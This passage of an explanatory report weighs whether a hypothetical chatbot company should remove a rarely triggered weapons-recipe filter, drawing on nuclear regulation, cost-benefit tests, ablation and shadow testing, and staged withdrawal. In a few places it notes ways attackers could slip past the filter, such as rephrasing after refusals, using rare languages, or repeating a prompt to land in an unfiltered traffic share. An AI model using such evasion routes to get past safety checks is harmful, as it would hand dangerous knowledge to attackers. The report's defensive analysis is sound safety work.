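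Like any PFD, these totals depend on the mix of prompts, and testers can only include the kinds of attack they think of. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) gives an example of an underestimated risk from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. In September 2008, an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow well above the worst case considered credible in an earlier risk analysis. Tests can also miss failures, so a safeguard that works on a different principle from the others has some value even when testers can't name a failure that only it would stop.

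### Safeguards that acquire a second purpose

People may come to depend on a safeguard for something other than its original purpose. The second employee in Uber's cars was there to record events, but the NTSB considers that this person also watched the road and reminded the operator of her duties. When a tablet replaced the second employee for recording, the operator lost that support and had another reason to look away from the road. If Uber had checked only whether one person could do the official work of two, it would have found that one could, and missed this loss.

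Protection systems also let the LHC's operators store more energy in its proton beams. A beam's stored energy is the number of bunches, times the protons in each bunch, times the energy of each proton. Physicists want all three to be high, but a beam with more energy can do more damage if it is uncontrolled. Sakharov argues that protection systems therefore react to failures and also set the boundaries within which physicists can trust the machine, which helps determine how far operators may raise the beam's intensity.

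His argument is largely conceptual, but it shows that calculations based only on prevented accidents miss some of a safeguard's value. If CERN removed a beam-shutdown device that had not activated for years, the operators might have to run a weaker beam and collect less data every day. The device would have been useful throughout those years because it allowed them to run the stronger beam.

The chatbot's filter could have a similar role. The company may let its model answer detailed chemistry questions because the filter checks for weapons recipes. Without the filter, the company would have to make the model more cautious, and chemists would get more refusals. If it removed the filter without changing the model, it would be taking a risk that nobody had approved. Other teams may also use the filter's log to find accounts to ban, or use the blocked requests to train later safeguards.

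These uses rarely appear in the filter's original specification. To find them, the managers can check which programs read the filter's output and ask other teams what they would have to change if it were removed. They should also review past decisions to release new models or abilities. If reviewers approved web access for the model assuming the filter would be running, they need to reconsider that approval before the filter is removed.

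## Weighing a rare loss against cost, false alarms and complexity

A filter may cost more than it is worth even if it stops requests that nothing else would stop. The managers of the hypothetical chatbot company know that their filter costs $2 million a year. They don't know how much loss a harmful answer would cause, but they can calculate how large the loss would have to be for the filter to pay for itself.

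### The break-even loss

The filter breaks even when the harm it prevents in a year equals its yearly cost:

break-even loss per harm = yearly cost ÷ (demands per year × (1 − PFD))

The filter's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.2, so it stops 80% of the harms it is meant to catch. After 90 days without a trigger, the upper limit on demands is about 15 a year. At that rate, the filter would stop about 12.2 harms a year and repay its cost if each would have caused a loss of at least $164,000. At one demand in ten years, it would stop 0.08 harms a year, and the break-even loss would be $25 million. The company's record is consistent with both rates, although the break-even losses differ by a factor of about 150.

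A harm here is a usable weapons recipe that reaches a user. Most people who got one would probably never carry out an attack, because they lack the materials, the skill or the will. The loss per harm is therefore the chance that a recipe leads to an attack, multiplied by the loss from the attack. Suppose the deaths, injuries and damage from an attack are valued at $10 billion. At 15 demands a year, the filter breaks even if one recipe in 61,000 leads to an attack. At one demand every ten years, one in 400 must do so. Weapons experts can discuss those odds more usefully than a price for a harmful answer.

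Other protections raise the break-even loss. If staff who review suspicious accounts would stop half of these users in time anyway, each harm has to be twice as large to justify the filter.

### Counting false activations

The filter wrongly blocks about 5,000 requests a day, or 1.8 million a year. At the upper limit of 12.2 true activations a year, the filter makes about 150,000 wrong blocks for each correct one. With one demand in ten years, the figure is nearly 23 million. A reviewer who spent a minute on each of 150,000 blocked requests would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work, to find one true activation.

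The filter may be worthwhile despite these ratios, because its value also depends on how much harm it prevents. Wasting a minute each for 150,000 people would be well worth it to prevent a mass poisoning but hard to justify for stopping a single scam email. The managers have to estimate the cost of a wrong block in money and add it to the cost of running the filter.

| Cost of one wrong block | Total yearly cost | Break-even loss at 15 demands a year | At one demand a year | At one demand in ten years |
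|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.0 million | $164,000 | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| $0.10 | $2.2 million | $179,000 | $2.7 million | $27 million |
| $1 | $3.8 million | $314,000 | $4.8 million | $48 million |
| $10 | $20.3 million | $1.7 million | $25 million | $253 million |

If each wrong block costs about $1.10, wrong blocks cost as much in total as the filter itself. A user who needs 30 seconds to rephrase a question loses about 17 cents' worth of time at $20 an hour. If one blocked user in 100 cancels a subscription worth $200 to the company, that adds an average of $2 per block. On those figures, wrong blocks cost more than the filter itself, although they don't appear in its budget.

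An average cost can also obscure who is most affected. Wrong blocks by a weapons filter probably fall mostly on chemists, toxicologists and emergency doctors. If 2,000 of them received all 5,000 daily blocks, each would get two or three a day and might stop using the chatbot for work. For a doctor treating a pesticide poisoning, a wrong block could do far more harm than wasting a dollar's worth of time, so keeping the filter can also cause a rare and serious loss.

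The managers can also keep the filter but change it. Suppose a higher threshold would halve the wrong blocks but reduce the share of demands caught from 80% to 70%. At $1 a block, the company's users would save $912,500 a year. With 15 demands a year, about 1.5 more harms would get through each year, so the change is worthwhile only if each harm costs less than about $600,000. With one demand in ten years, the change is worthwhile if each harm costs less than about $91 million. A cheaper classifier would reduce the running cost, but the company would still have to check how many harmless requests it blocks.

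False alarms can also lead people to weaken a safeguard without removing it, as Uber did when it delayed its test cars' emergency braking by a second.

### When expected loss misleads

All these calculations use expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. This works well for frequent small losses, because over many years the actual total comes close to the expected one. It is less reliable for a filter against weapons recipes, where the loss would be rare and large.

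Avoiding a very large loss may be worth more than the loss's expected value. An attack that costs $10 billion once in 10,000 years has an expected cost of $1 million a year, so a filter that prevents it for $2 million a year costs more than it saves on average. A company that could not survive the attack may still have reason to buy the filter, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss because a fire could ruin them. This reasoning has limits, because money spent on one remote danger is not available for others, and without limits a large enough imagined loss could justify any expense.

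Some losses are also irreversible. Even if the company can switch the filter back on in an hour, it cannot take back a recipe that someone has already copied. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when an action could do irreversible damage and better information is expected, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs leaves out. Keeping the filter for another six months would cost the company $1 million and wrongly block some requests. That is worth it only if the managers will use the time for tests that could change their decision.

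A different mistake is to rely on the most likely demand rate when the rate is uncertain. Suppose the managers are 90% confident that there is one demand in ten years, but think there is a 10% chance that there are 15 a year. Their best guess, one in ten years, gives a break-even loss of $25 million. But the probability-weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 15, or about 1.6 demands a year, which gives a break-even loss of $1.6 million. Using the best guess therefore understates the filter's value by a factor of 16, because nearly all of that value comes from the case the managers consider unlikely.

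Finally, the company would save $2 million by removing the filter, while other people would bear most of the loss. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company only 5% of the damage. At one demand a year and with no cost for wrong blocks, keeping the filter benefits society if a harm costs more than $2.5 million, but the company would save money by removing it unless the harm cost more than $50 million. Bankruptcy widens this gap, since a company with $1 billion in assets cannot pay for $10 billion of damage. A regulator can correct for this by counting everyone's losses.

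### The British test of gross disproportion

British safety law deliberately favours safety in weighing these problems. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers describe this duty as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The courts had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after falling rock killed a miner on an underground road. Under that judgment, an employer may leave out a precaution only if it can show that the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

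Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) added approximate limits. It generally regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it. Below about 1 in a million it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, employers have to weigh the cost of each precaution against its benefit:

leave out the precaution only if cost > disproportion factor × harm prevented

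An ordinary cost-benefit test uses a factor of 1. The law doesn't set a factor, but HSE's guidance mentions some from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. These were about 3 for risks to workers and 2 to 10 for risks to the public, with higher factors for higher risks.

If the chatbot company has one demand a year and each wrong block costs $1, the ordinary test favours removing the filter when a harm costs less than $4.8 million. A factor of 3 lowers that limit to $1.6 million, and a factor of 10 lowers it to about $480,000. The factor therefore changes the decision only if the managers believe a harm would cost between the lowered limit and $4.8 million.

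Economists object that the factor wastes resources, because a company that has to spend up to $10 to prevent $1 of harm could often prevent more harm by spending the money elsewhere. If analysts have already used pessimistic estimates of the risk, applying the factor can also count the same doubt twice. Employers complain that the word "gross" is vague and that they may only learn what it means in court, after an accident.

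Others consider the test too lenient because it lets employers leave a known danger in place when removing it would be expensive. The European Commission argued before the European Court of Justice that Britain's qualification weakened employers' duties under European law. The court rejected the case in 2007, finding that the Commission had not proved it.

The factor makes most sense as a rough correction for losses that the calculation leaves out and for the fact that the person who saves the money seldom bears the risk. A factor of 10 is hard to defend if the managers have already included the harm to other people, used the average demand rate and allowed for very large losses, but even 10 may be too low if they have counted only their own costs.

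Under this test, an employer who can show that installing a guard would be grossly disproportionate may have more trouble justifying the removal of an existing one, because most of the money has already been spent. British engineers call an argument for removal on grounds of cost "reverse ALARP", and regulators have been reluctant to accept it, which keeps some useless safeguards in place along with the useful ones.

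American radiation rules contain a related phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed deleting the phrase while keeping the rules' specific exposure limits. Plants would still have to stay under those limits but would face less pressure to reduce exposure further.

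### Hydrogen recombiners in US nuclear plants

The NRC also set the strongest precedent for dropping a safeguard against a rare event. In 2003 it stopped requiring nuclear plants to have hydrogen recombiners because it had studied the accidents the devices were for and found that they would make almost no difference. It did not base its case on how often plants used them.

If a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, can become hot enough to react with steam and produce hydrogen. The hydrogen collects in the containment, the strong sealed structure around the reactor, where it could burn or explode. A recombiner combines the hydrogen with oxygen in a controlled way to form water.

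According to the NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003), the notice that announced the change, a 1978 rule required operators to plan for the hydrogen produced if up to 5% of the cladding reacted. That was five times the amount expected from the design-basis accident, the standard accident a plant must be able to withstand. But the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island oxidised about 45% of the cladding. The NRC then required stronger measures, including recombiners at plants that had relied mainly on venting or diluting the gas.

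Research in the following two decades showed that the recombiners could handle only small releases of hydrogen, which would not break the containment early in an accident even without them. A release large enough to break it would overwhelm them. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for 50.44* concludes that recombiners would be ineffective for the first 24 hours after damage to the reactor core began. After that, operators would have time to vent the gas or take other action.

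Recombiners might have helped in one case. Plants with two containment designs, Mark I and Mark II, keep so little oxygen in the containment that hydrogen cannot burn. Over several days, however, radiation could split enough water to supply the missing oxygen. The NRC put the benefit of preventing the resulting late failures at $21,320, while removing the requirement would save about $437,500 per plant, or about $46 million across all 103 plants. These are present values over an average remaining life of 35 years, with future costs discounted at 7% a year.

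The calculation also included effects on the health of workers and the public, and damage to property on and off the site. At most plants, these items together favoured removal by $12,000, perhaps because workers would no longer be exposed to radiation while servicing the devices. The NRC was therefore not giving up a noticeable amount of public safety to save the industry money.

It kept the measures that dealt with large releases of hydrogen.

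| Measure | What the NRC did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recombiners and backup purge systems | Dropped the requirement | They dealt with a release too small to threaten the containment early |
| Low-oxygen atmosphere in Mark I and II containments | Kept it | These containments are small and would probably fail if hydrogen burned in them |
| Igniters in Mark III and ice condenser containments | Kept the requirement for hydrogen control | Burning the gas early prevents a dangerous build-up |
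| Mixing of the containment atmosphere | Kept it | Mixing prevents local pockets of explosive gas |
| Hydrogen monitors | Kept them, but relaxed the equipment standards | Operators need the readings to judge damage to the core |

Bob Christie, an engineer who had petitioned for the change, wanted the NRC to drop the monitors too. The NRC refused because emergency staff had come to use the readings for other decisions, such as whether to vent the containment. But it did relax the standards for the monitors, which saved an estimated $517,000 per plant, more than dropping the recombiners did. If the chatbot company's managers find the filter's log more useful than its blocks, they could similarly keep the log and stop blocking.

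The NRC also made the change in steps. In 1999 it exempted one plant, San Onofre in California, from the hydrogen requirements. A wider study followed, and then a proposal for public comment. An independent advisory committee recommended approval of the draft final rule. Besides identifying requirements to remove, the study found that some igniters would not work during a power cut, and the NRC opened a separate review of whether to improve them.

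French regulators, by contrast, ordered the power company EDF in June 2001 to install recombiners in all its pressurised water reactors by the end of 2007. The NRC attributes the difference to the two countries' assumptions about how much hydrogen an accident would produce, when it would ignite and how much a containment must withstand. The French also required a different device. Their recombiners were passive, so they would work without electricity, and each plant would have about 40, enough for a severe accident. France's decision is therefore a reason to consider a better safeguard, but only weak evidence that the old American recombiners were worth keeping.

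In 2011, hydrogen explosions wrecked several reactor buildings at Fukushima in Japan. The NRC then reviewed its hydrogen controls again. The review included the 2003 studies, according to a Federal Register notice (2020). The recombiners that the NRC had stopped requiring would probably have done little in such an accident, because they were much too small and many needed electricity, which Fukushima had lost.

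The recombiner decision would justify removing the chatbot's filter if tests showed that the filter stopped only requests the model would refuse anyway and missed the disguised ones that the model answers. It provides much less support for removing a filter that stops dangerous requests merely because such requests are rare.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

For changes at a single plant, the NRC has a general method, known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current text, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets out five principles for a proposed change:

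1. It meets current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, the NRC's term for layered protection.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

The guide uses two measures for the fourth principle: how often the reactor core would be damaged, and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could be protected. All figures in the table are frequencies per reactor per year.

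| NRC's response to the proposed increase | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total risk | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Considers it only if the plant's total risk is low enough | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000, with a total below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million, with a total below 1 in 100,000 |
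| Does not normally consider it | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million |

The NRC treats these limits as approximate and compares them with average estimates of risk, which account for uncertainty about the inputs. It also expects operators to track the combined effect of successive changes, since small increases can add up.

The guide is stricter than a cost-benefit test. The NRC writes that it could have let plants drop any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and cost more than its safety benefit justified. It chose instead to allow only small increases in risk, because its estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

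Operators also have to consider why each requirement exists before they ask to change it. They should not rely too heavily on procedures and human actions to make up for lost equipment, and they should use the same analysis to find requirements that need strengthening, as the hydrogen study did.

The chatbot company could set similar limits. Suppose it accepts at most one harmful answer in ten years overall and, like the NRC, lets a single change use up no more than a tenth of that. Removing the filter could then add at most one harmful answer in 100 years. Even with one demand in ten years, removal would add 0.08 harmful answers a year, or about one every 12 years. That is eight times the limit, so the company would keep the filter, even though removal would pass a cost-benefit test for any loss below $25 million.

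The 2018 text, the guide's third revision, was still in use in July 2026, when the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) referred to it in a letter on *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The proposed rule would let operators approve some changes themselves, but only if the increase in core damage stayed below 1 in 2 million a year and the increase in large early releases below 1 in 20 million. These limits are half the guide's limits for a very small change. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the rule strips out "unnecessary conservatism".

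ACRS supports the proposal but points out that operators would get detailed guidance on the numbers and little on how to judge whether defence in depth and safety margins remain adequate. NRC staff now check those judgements. Under the new rule, the company that saves the money would make them, so the committee recommends that the NRC focus on them in its early audits.

### Safety clutter

Some researchers argue that unneeded safety measures do harm. In a 2018 paper, Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for work done in the name of safety that doesn't make operations safer. They say it arises when organisations duplicate activities, apply a precaution where it isn't needed, or specify more detail than a task requires. At the chatbot company, two teams might write separate risk assessments of the filter, or reviewers might have to complete a weapons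 checklist for a chatbot that only books restaurants.

Clutter takes time away from useful safety work, and staff who have to follow pointless rules may start to treat all safety rules as paperwork. It also accumulates, because managers look responsible when they add a rule after an accident but risk being blamed for the next accident if they remove one. Rae, Provan and colleagues therefore want organisations to look for clutter deliberately.

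Their argument is convincing for procedures that staff carry out every day, because staff can often tell whether a form changes anything. It is weaker for a safeguard against a rare event, since an employee who has never seen a genuine weapons request cannot easily judge whether the filter would stop one. Their paper is also mainly about what people do in organisations, whereas an automatic filter needs little attention unless it produces many false alarms. The managers could reasonably begin with the meetings, reports and approvals that have been added around the filter.

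### Complexity as a source of failure

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some systems, parts interact in ways nobody expects, and a failure spreads before anyone can respond. Perrow argues that serious accidents in such systems are unavoidable and that safety devices can make them more likely, because each device adds parts that can interact with the rest. One of his cases is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where a piece of zirconium came loose in 1966, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. The designers had added the zirconium late, as an extra safety measure. Perrow also warns that people may use a safety device to take more risk, as when ships with radar sail faster in fog.

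Engineers share part of the concern about complexity. Willeke (2016) explains in *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* that complex systems are more likely to contain hidden errors, which may stay dormant until an unusual combination of settings occurs. He also shows that a machine that needs all N of its identical components to work fails N times as often as one component alone. Yet he recommends built-in redundancy as an effective way to reduce lost operating time. An additional component makes a machine less reliable if the machine stops whenever that component fails, but more reliable if the component can take over when another fails.

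Researchers at Berkeley responded to Perrow with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where organisations run complex and dangerous operations with few serious accidents. The researchers credit training, backups and constant attention to small errors. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, objects that Perrow's concepts are too vague to test and that his theory applies to very few accidents. In his 1993 history of safety in the US nuclear arsenal, Scott Sagan found more support for Perrow than for the Berkeley researchers, including cases in which safety measures themselves contributed to dangerous incidents. Good organisations can probably manage much of the added complexity, but the attention this requires is a continuing expense.

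None of this shows that a particular safeguard does more harm than good. Someone who wants to remove the filter because it adds complexity should be able to describe a failure the complexity could cause and estimate how often it would happen. For example, the chatbot may stop answering whenever the filter is down. Four hours of downtime a year would then leave about 1.7 million requests unanswered, nearly as many as the filter wrongly blocks in a year. The company could let requests through during an outage instead, but an attacker who noticed would face no filter for four hours. A backup filter would avoid both problems, but the company would have to maintain another component.

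## Testing a safeguard and withdrawing it step by step

The managers of the hypothetical chatbot company have so far relied mostly on estimates. Testing can replace some of these with measurements, and withdrawing the filter in stages limits the damage if the measurements are wrong. The table lists the steps in order, with the result required before the company moves to the next one. The managers should set these requirements before they start, because a team that hopes to save $2 million a year may be tempted to excuse a bad result.

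| Step | What the company does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test demands | Sends the filter prompts that it should block | The filter stops the share it is supposed to stop, and every block appears in the log |
| 2. Ablation test | Runs the same prompts with and without the filter | Removal adds less harm than a limit fixed beforehand |
| 3. Shadow mode | Tries the planned arrangement on live traffic without letting it act | It would have let through nothing dangerous that the present filter stops |
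| 4. Cheaper options | Compares removal with less expensive versions of the filter | No cheaper version prevents enough harm to repay its cost |
| 5. Small withdrawal | Switches the filter off for about 1% of traffic | Other systems keep working, no reinstatement trigger occurs, and staff can restore the filter quickly |
| 6. Expansion | Extends the withdrawal while watching for triggers | Each stage runs for its full period without a trigger |

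A filter that fails the first step needs repair before the company can judge whether to remove it.

### Test demands and proof testing

If a valve in a process plant rusts shut, it stays broken until the next proof test (a scheduled artificial demand). If it breaks at a random moment between two tests, it will on average have been broken for half the interval by the time someone finds out. This gives an approximation for the average probability of failure on demand (PFD):

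PFD ≈ undetected failure rate × test interval / 2

Suppose a valve develops an undetected failure once in 50 years on average, a rate of 0.02 a year. If it is tested every year, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01. Testing it every three months lowers the PFD to 0.0025, which moves the valve from the safety integrity level (SIL) 1 range to the SIL 2 range. The approximation is good as long as the failure rate times the test interval stays below about 0.1.

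Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* notes that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) does not depend on the demand rate as such, so ten years without a demand are no evidence that a valve works. Plants still have a reason to test less often. Process Engineering's *Optimising the proof test burden* explains that proof tests add to the time plants spend shut down. Doubling the interval between tests halves the number of tests but doubles the PFD.

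The formula also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. Britain's Health and Safety Executive mentions this assumption in its guidance, *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. If yearly tests find only 90% of the valve's faults and the other 10% remain for ten years, the average PFD is 0.009 + 0.01, or 0.019, which is nearly twice the figure the formula gives.

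A software update can disconnect a filter. If this happens once in two years and nobody notices until the next test, the filter would be unavailable about 2% of the time with monthly tests and less than 0.1% with daily tests. A daily software test costs almost nothing, so the company has little excuse for leaving an outage undiscovered for weeks. Reducing the 20% of dangerous requests that the filter misses when it is running normally would require a better filter rather than more frequent testing.

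### How many test demands are enough

To show at 95% confidence that a safeguard stops at least 99% of demands, testers need about 300 test demands without a failure. This uses the same calculation as the rule of three, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just below 0.05. One failure raises the total to about 470, and two raise it to about 630.

A filter that stops 99.5% of the prompts it should stop would still fail the 300-prompt test almost four times in five, because the test allows no misses and the filter would usually miss at least one prompt. Testers can avoid this with a longer test that allows some misses. With 2,000 prompts and up to 12 misses, the same filter would pass about four times in five, while a filter that stops only 99% would pass less than 5% of the time. Testers have to choose the number of prompts and allowed misses in advance. If they keep adding prompts until the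 filter passes, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

The prompts also have to be independent, because 300 rewordings of three attacks are closer to three tests than to 300. The company's filter stops about 80% of dangerous prompts, so it will not meet a 99% standard, but the managers can use a fixed set of prompts to check that it has not deteriorated. The filter should stop about 240 of 300 prompts. Stopping fewer than about 226 would be unlikely by chance alone and would be a reason to look for a fault.

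### Running an ablation test

The company should run the ablation test on dangerous prompts in a closed environment, so that no recipe reaches the public. The two runs must be identical except for the filter, with the same model version, system instructions and tools. As with the forecasts of rare failures, testers should sample several answers per prompt and, where they can, run the filter over those same answers.

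Whether the filter can be removed depends on the share of dangerous prompts that only it stops. The managers decided earlier to accept at most one additional harmful answer in 100 years, or 0.01 a year, from removing it. The more dangerous prompts arrive each year, the smaller that share must be.

| Dangerous requests a year | Largest acceptable share that only the filter stops | Prompts needed, if none of them is such a case |
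|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.07% | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1 in ten years | 10% | about 30 |

In the hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the filter was the only safeguard that stopped 50 of them, or 5%. Removing it would then be acceptable only if dangerous requests arrived less than once every five years. If one arrived every ten years, removal would add 0.005 harmful answers a year, which is within the limit. The managers had calculated 0.08 for the same case because they assumed nothing else would stop the requests the filter blocks. An ablation test can therefore reverse a decision to keep a safeguard as well as a decision to remove one.

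The company should also run ordinary requests through both versions. This measures how many chemists and doctors would get answers that the filter now blocks. It may also show that another program stops working when the filter's output disappears.

### Using shadow mode without removing protection

Companies can safely test a new filter in shadow mode, where it only records what it would block. But putting an existing filter into shadow mode ends its protection at once, so a company should keep that filter blocking while testing the planned arrangement alongside it.

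If the company plans to switch to a cheaper filter, it can run both filters on live traffic and examine the requests on which they disagree. Suppose the present filter blocks 5,000 requests a day and the cheaper one would block 2,000 of those. Over 90 days they would disagree on 270,000 requests. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of these and found nothing dangerous, the full set could still contain about 270 dangerous requests. The company would learn more by sending copies of all 270,000 to the unfiltered model in a closed environment, having a program judge the answers, and asking experts to read those it marks as harmful.

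The managers can test full removal in the same way by sending copies of all 450,000 blocked requests to the unfiltered model. If the model produced no usable recipe, they would no longer have to worry about blocked requests that nobody had read. Even so, finding no harmful answers in 90 days would be consistent with a rate of up to 12 a year. The test also misses any follow-up attempts users would have made. After a refusal, a determined user might have rephrased the request five times and succeeded on the last try.

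### Comparing removal with cheaper options

Before removing the filter, the managers should ask whether a cheaper version would keep most of the benefit. The next table compares two options, using hypothetical figures. The first adds an initial check that costs a tenth as much per request as the full filter. This check passes 5% of all traffic on to the full filter, including 95% of the dangerous requests that the full filter would stop. The second applies the filter only to conversations about chemistry and biology, which make up 10% of traffic but contain 90% of those dangerous requests.

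| Option | Running cost a year | Dangerous requests stopped | Wrong blocks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present filter | $2.0 million | 80% | 5,000 |
| Higher threshold | $2.0 million | 70% | 2,500 |
| Cheap first check, then the full filter | $0.3 million | 76% | up to 5,000 |
| Chemistry and biology only | $0.2 million, plus the cost of sorting | 72% | up to 5,000 |
| Random 10% of requests | $0.2 million | 8% | 500 |
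| No filter | $0 | 0% | 0 |

The first check saves $1.7 million a year and lets through another 4% of dangerous requests. With 15 dangerous requests a year, that means 0.6 more harmful answers a year, so the saving is worthwhile if each harmful answer costs less than about $2.8 million.

Adding a first check has a larger effect on the decision about removal. With one dangerous request in ten years, the present filter repays its running cost only if a harmful answer costs at least $25 million. A first check lowers that threshold to about $4 million. If a harmful answer costs $10 million, the present filter is too expensive, but removing it altogether would be a mistake because the version with a first check is still worth running. A company that compared removal only with the present filter would overlook that option.

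Sampling is a poor way to prevent a rare, severe harm, because 90% of requests go unchecked. It is more useful for finding persistent attackers. Someone who makes 20 dangerous requests has about an 81% chance of triggering at least one block, after which the company can suspend the account, though the person may already have the recipe by then. A higher threshold reduces wrong blocks but not the running cost.

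### Withdrawing the filter for 1% of traffic

Suppose the company decides to remove its filter entirely and starts by switching it off for 1% of its 10 million daily requests. In 30 days, 3 million requests go through without it. If one request in a billion would get a recipe, the trial has a 99.7% chance of producing no harmful answers. The company would need 3 billion unfiltered requests without a harmful answer to show that the rate is below one in a billion, which would take 82 years at 100,000 requests a day.

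A much more dangerous system would probably also pass the trial. If the true rate were 100 times higher, the trial would still have a 74% chance of showing no harmful answers, although full removal would lead to about one a day. A trial with no harmful answers is therefore no reason to believe that they are rarer than the managers thought. The managers need to get that evidence from the ablation test and the estimate of how often people try.

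The trial is useful for measuring common effects. It should prevent about 1,500 wrong blocks in the month, which is enough to see whether fewer users complain or leave. It would also show whether answers arrive faster and whether other teams' programs depended on the filter.

The company has to choose the 1% carefully. If it picked requests at random, an attacker who sent the same prompt 100 times would have a 63% chance of reaching the unfiltered model at least once. Choosing accounts instead of requests makes this harder, though an attacker could open 100 accounts. The company could make the trial safer by limiting it to long-standing accounts with no suspicious history, but it would then learn less about the people the filter is meant to stop.

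Later stages might cover 10% of traffic for a month and 50% for three months. If the filter had been preventing 12 harmful answers a year, the expected number let through would be 0.01 in the first stage, 0.1 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Nearly all the trial's risk is in the last stage, so the managers should review the evidence again before starting it.

### Reinstatement triggers

During the withdrawal, the filter should keep scoring the unfiltered traffic without blocking it. Staff can then find most harmful answers within hours, although they can't take them back. The company saves no computing costs while the filter is still running.

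A trigger that requires actual harm comes too late for a weapons recipe, so most triggers should be earlier signs. The managers might choose these:

| Trigger | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|
| One confirmed harmful answer | The managers expected none for decades |
| Two dangerous requests in 90 days, in all traffic | If the true rate were one a year, this would happen only about 3% of the time |
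| A published method that gets past refusal training | The ablation test did not include it |
| A new model, or a new tool for the present one | Requests that were harmless may now be dangerous |
| More than a day without monitoring | The company could not see the other triggers |

Someone on duty should have the authority to restore the filter as soon as a trigger occurs, without waiting for a meeting. The company should also practise restoring it. If that takes six hours, the chatbot will receive 2.5 million requests in the meantime. Restoring refusal training would take much longer.

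The filter also has to stay usable after full withdrawal. If nobody runs or updates it, it may not work with the next model by the time a trigger occurs. Keeping a working copy and sending it test demands every month will use some of the $2 million that the company hoped to save.

### The written record

Process industries already have a model for recording such a decision. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires written procedures for what engineers call management of change. Its rule, reproduced in the Department of Energy's handbook *Management of Change* (2004), covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters and the time it needs. A parallel rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reproduced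 by the compliance-guide publisher J. J. Keller, lists authorization as the fifth item.

A rarely triggered safeguard needs a few more entries, because the people who later review the decision will have no accidents to learn from.

| Entry | What the company might write about its filter |
|---|---|
| Reason for low use | Few people attempt this misuse, and the model refuses most who do; staff tested the log and the threshold |
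| Failures covered | Rare-language prompts that refusal training misses, and what will stop them now |
| Evidence | Results of each test, the prompts, the model version and the limits fixed beforehand |
| Doubts | No test covers attackers whom the filter deterred |
| Other uses of the filter | The account-review team reads its log and has agreed to a replacement |
| Signatures | The product manager who gains from the change, and a risk officer who does not |
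| Reinstatement triggers | The five conditions, who watches for each, and how long restoration takes |
| Review | In six months, or before any new model, whichever comes first |

The second signature matters because a product manager with a savings target to meet has a reason to read the evidence generously. The research organisation METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework for AI developers, with headings for assessment triggers, record keeping and a log of changes. A company without its own form could start from this framework.

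### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws require a company to reassess a changed system or to publish and justify the change, but few require it to keep a particular safeguard.

| Rule | Date | Duty when a safeguard changes | Must the company keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US process-safety rules | In force since the 1990s | Review and authorise the change beforehand | Not under the change procedure itself |
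| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Only if the system cannot meet the requirements without it |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 | Assess and mitigate the risk | Only if nothing else mitigates the risk adequately |
| EU AI Act, ban on certain sexual imagery | From 2 December 2026 | Keep effective safeguards where the imagery is foreseeable and reproducible | Yes, or replace it with one that works |
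| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Follow the published framework, and justify material changes to it | Only while the framework promises it |

OSHA's duty dates from its *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve of the same type. The trade magazine ISHN adds that employers must inform and train the employees whom a change affects, and that British sites with major chemical hazards also need written procedures. A separate British duty comes closer to requiring operators to keep safeguards. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* explains that operators must introduce measures against the risks they identify and maintain the equipment involved, even if that equipment reduces a risk by a factor of ten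 or less.

#### High-risk systems in the EU

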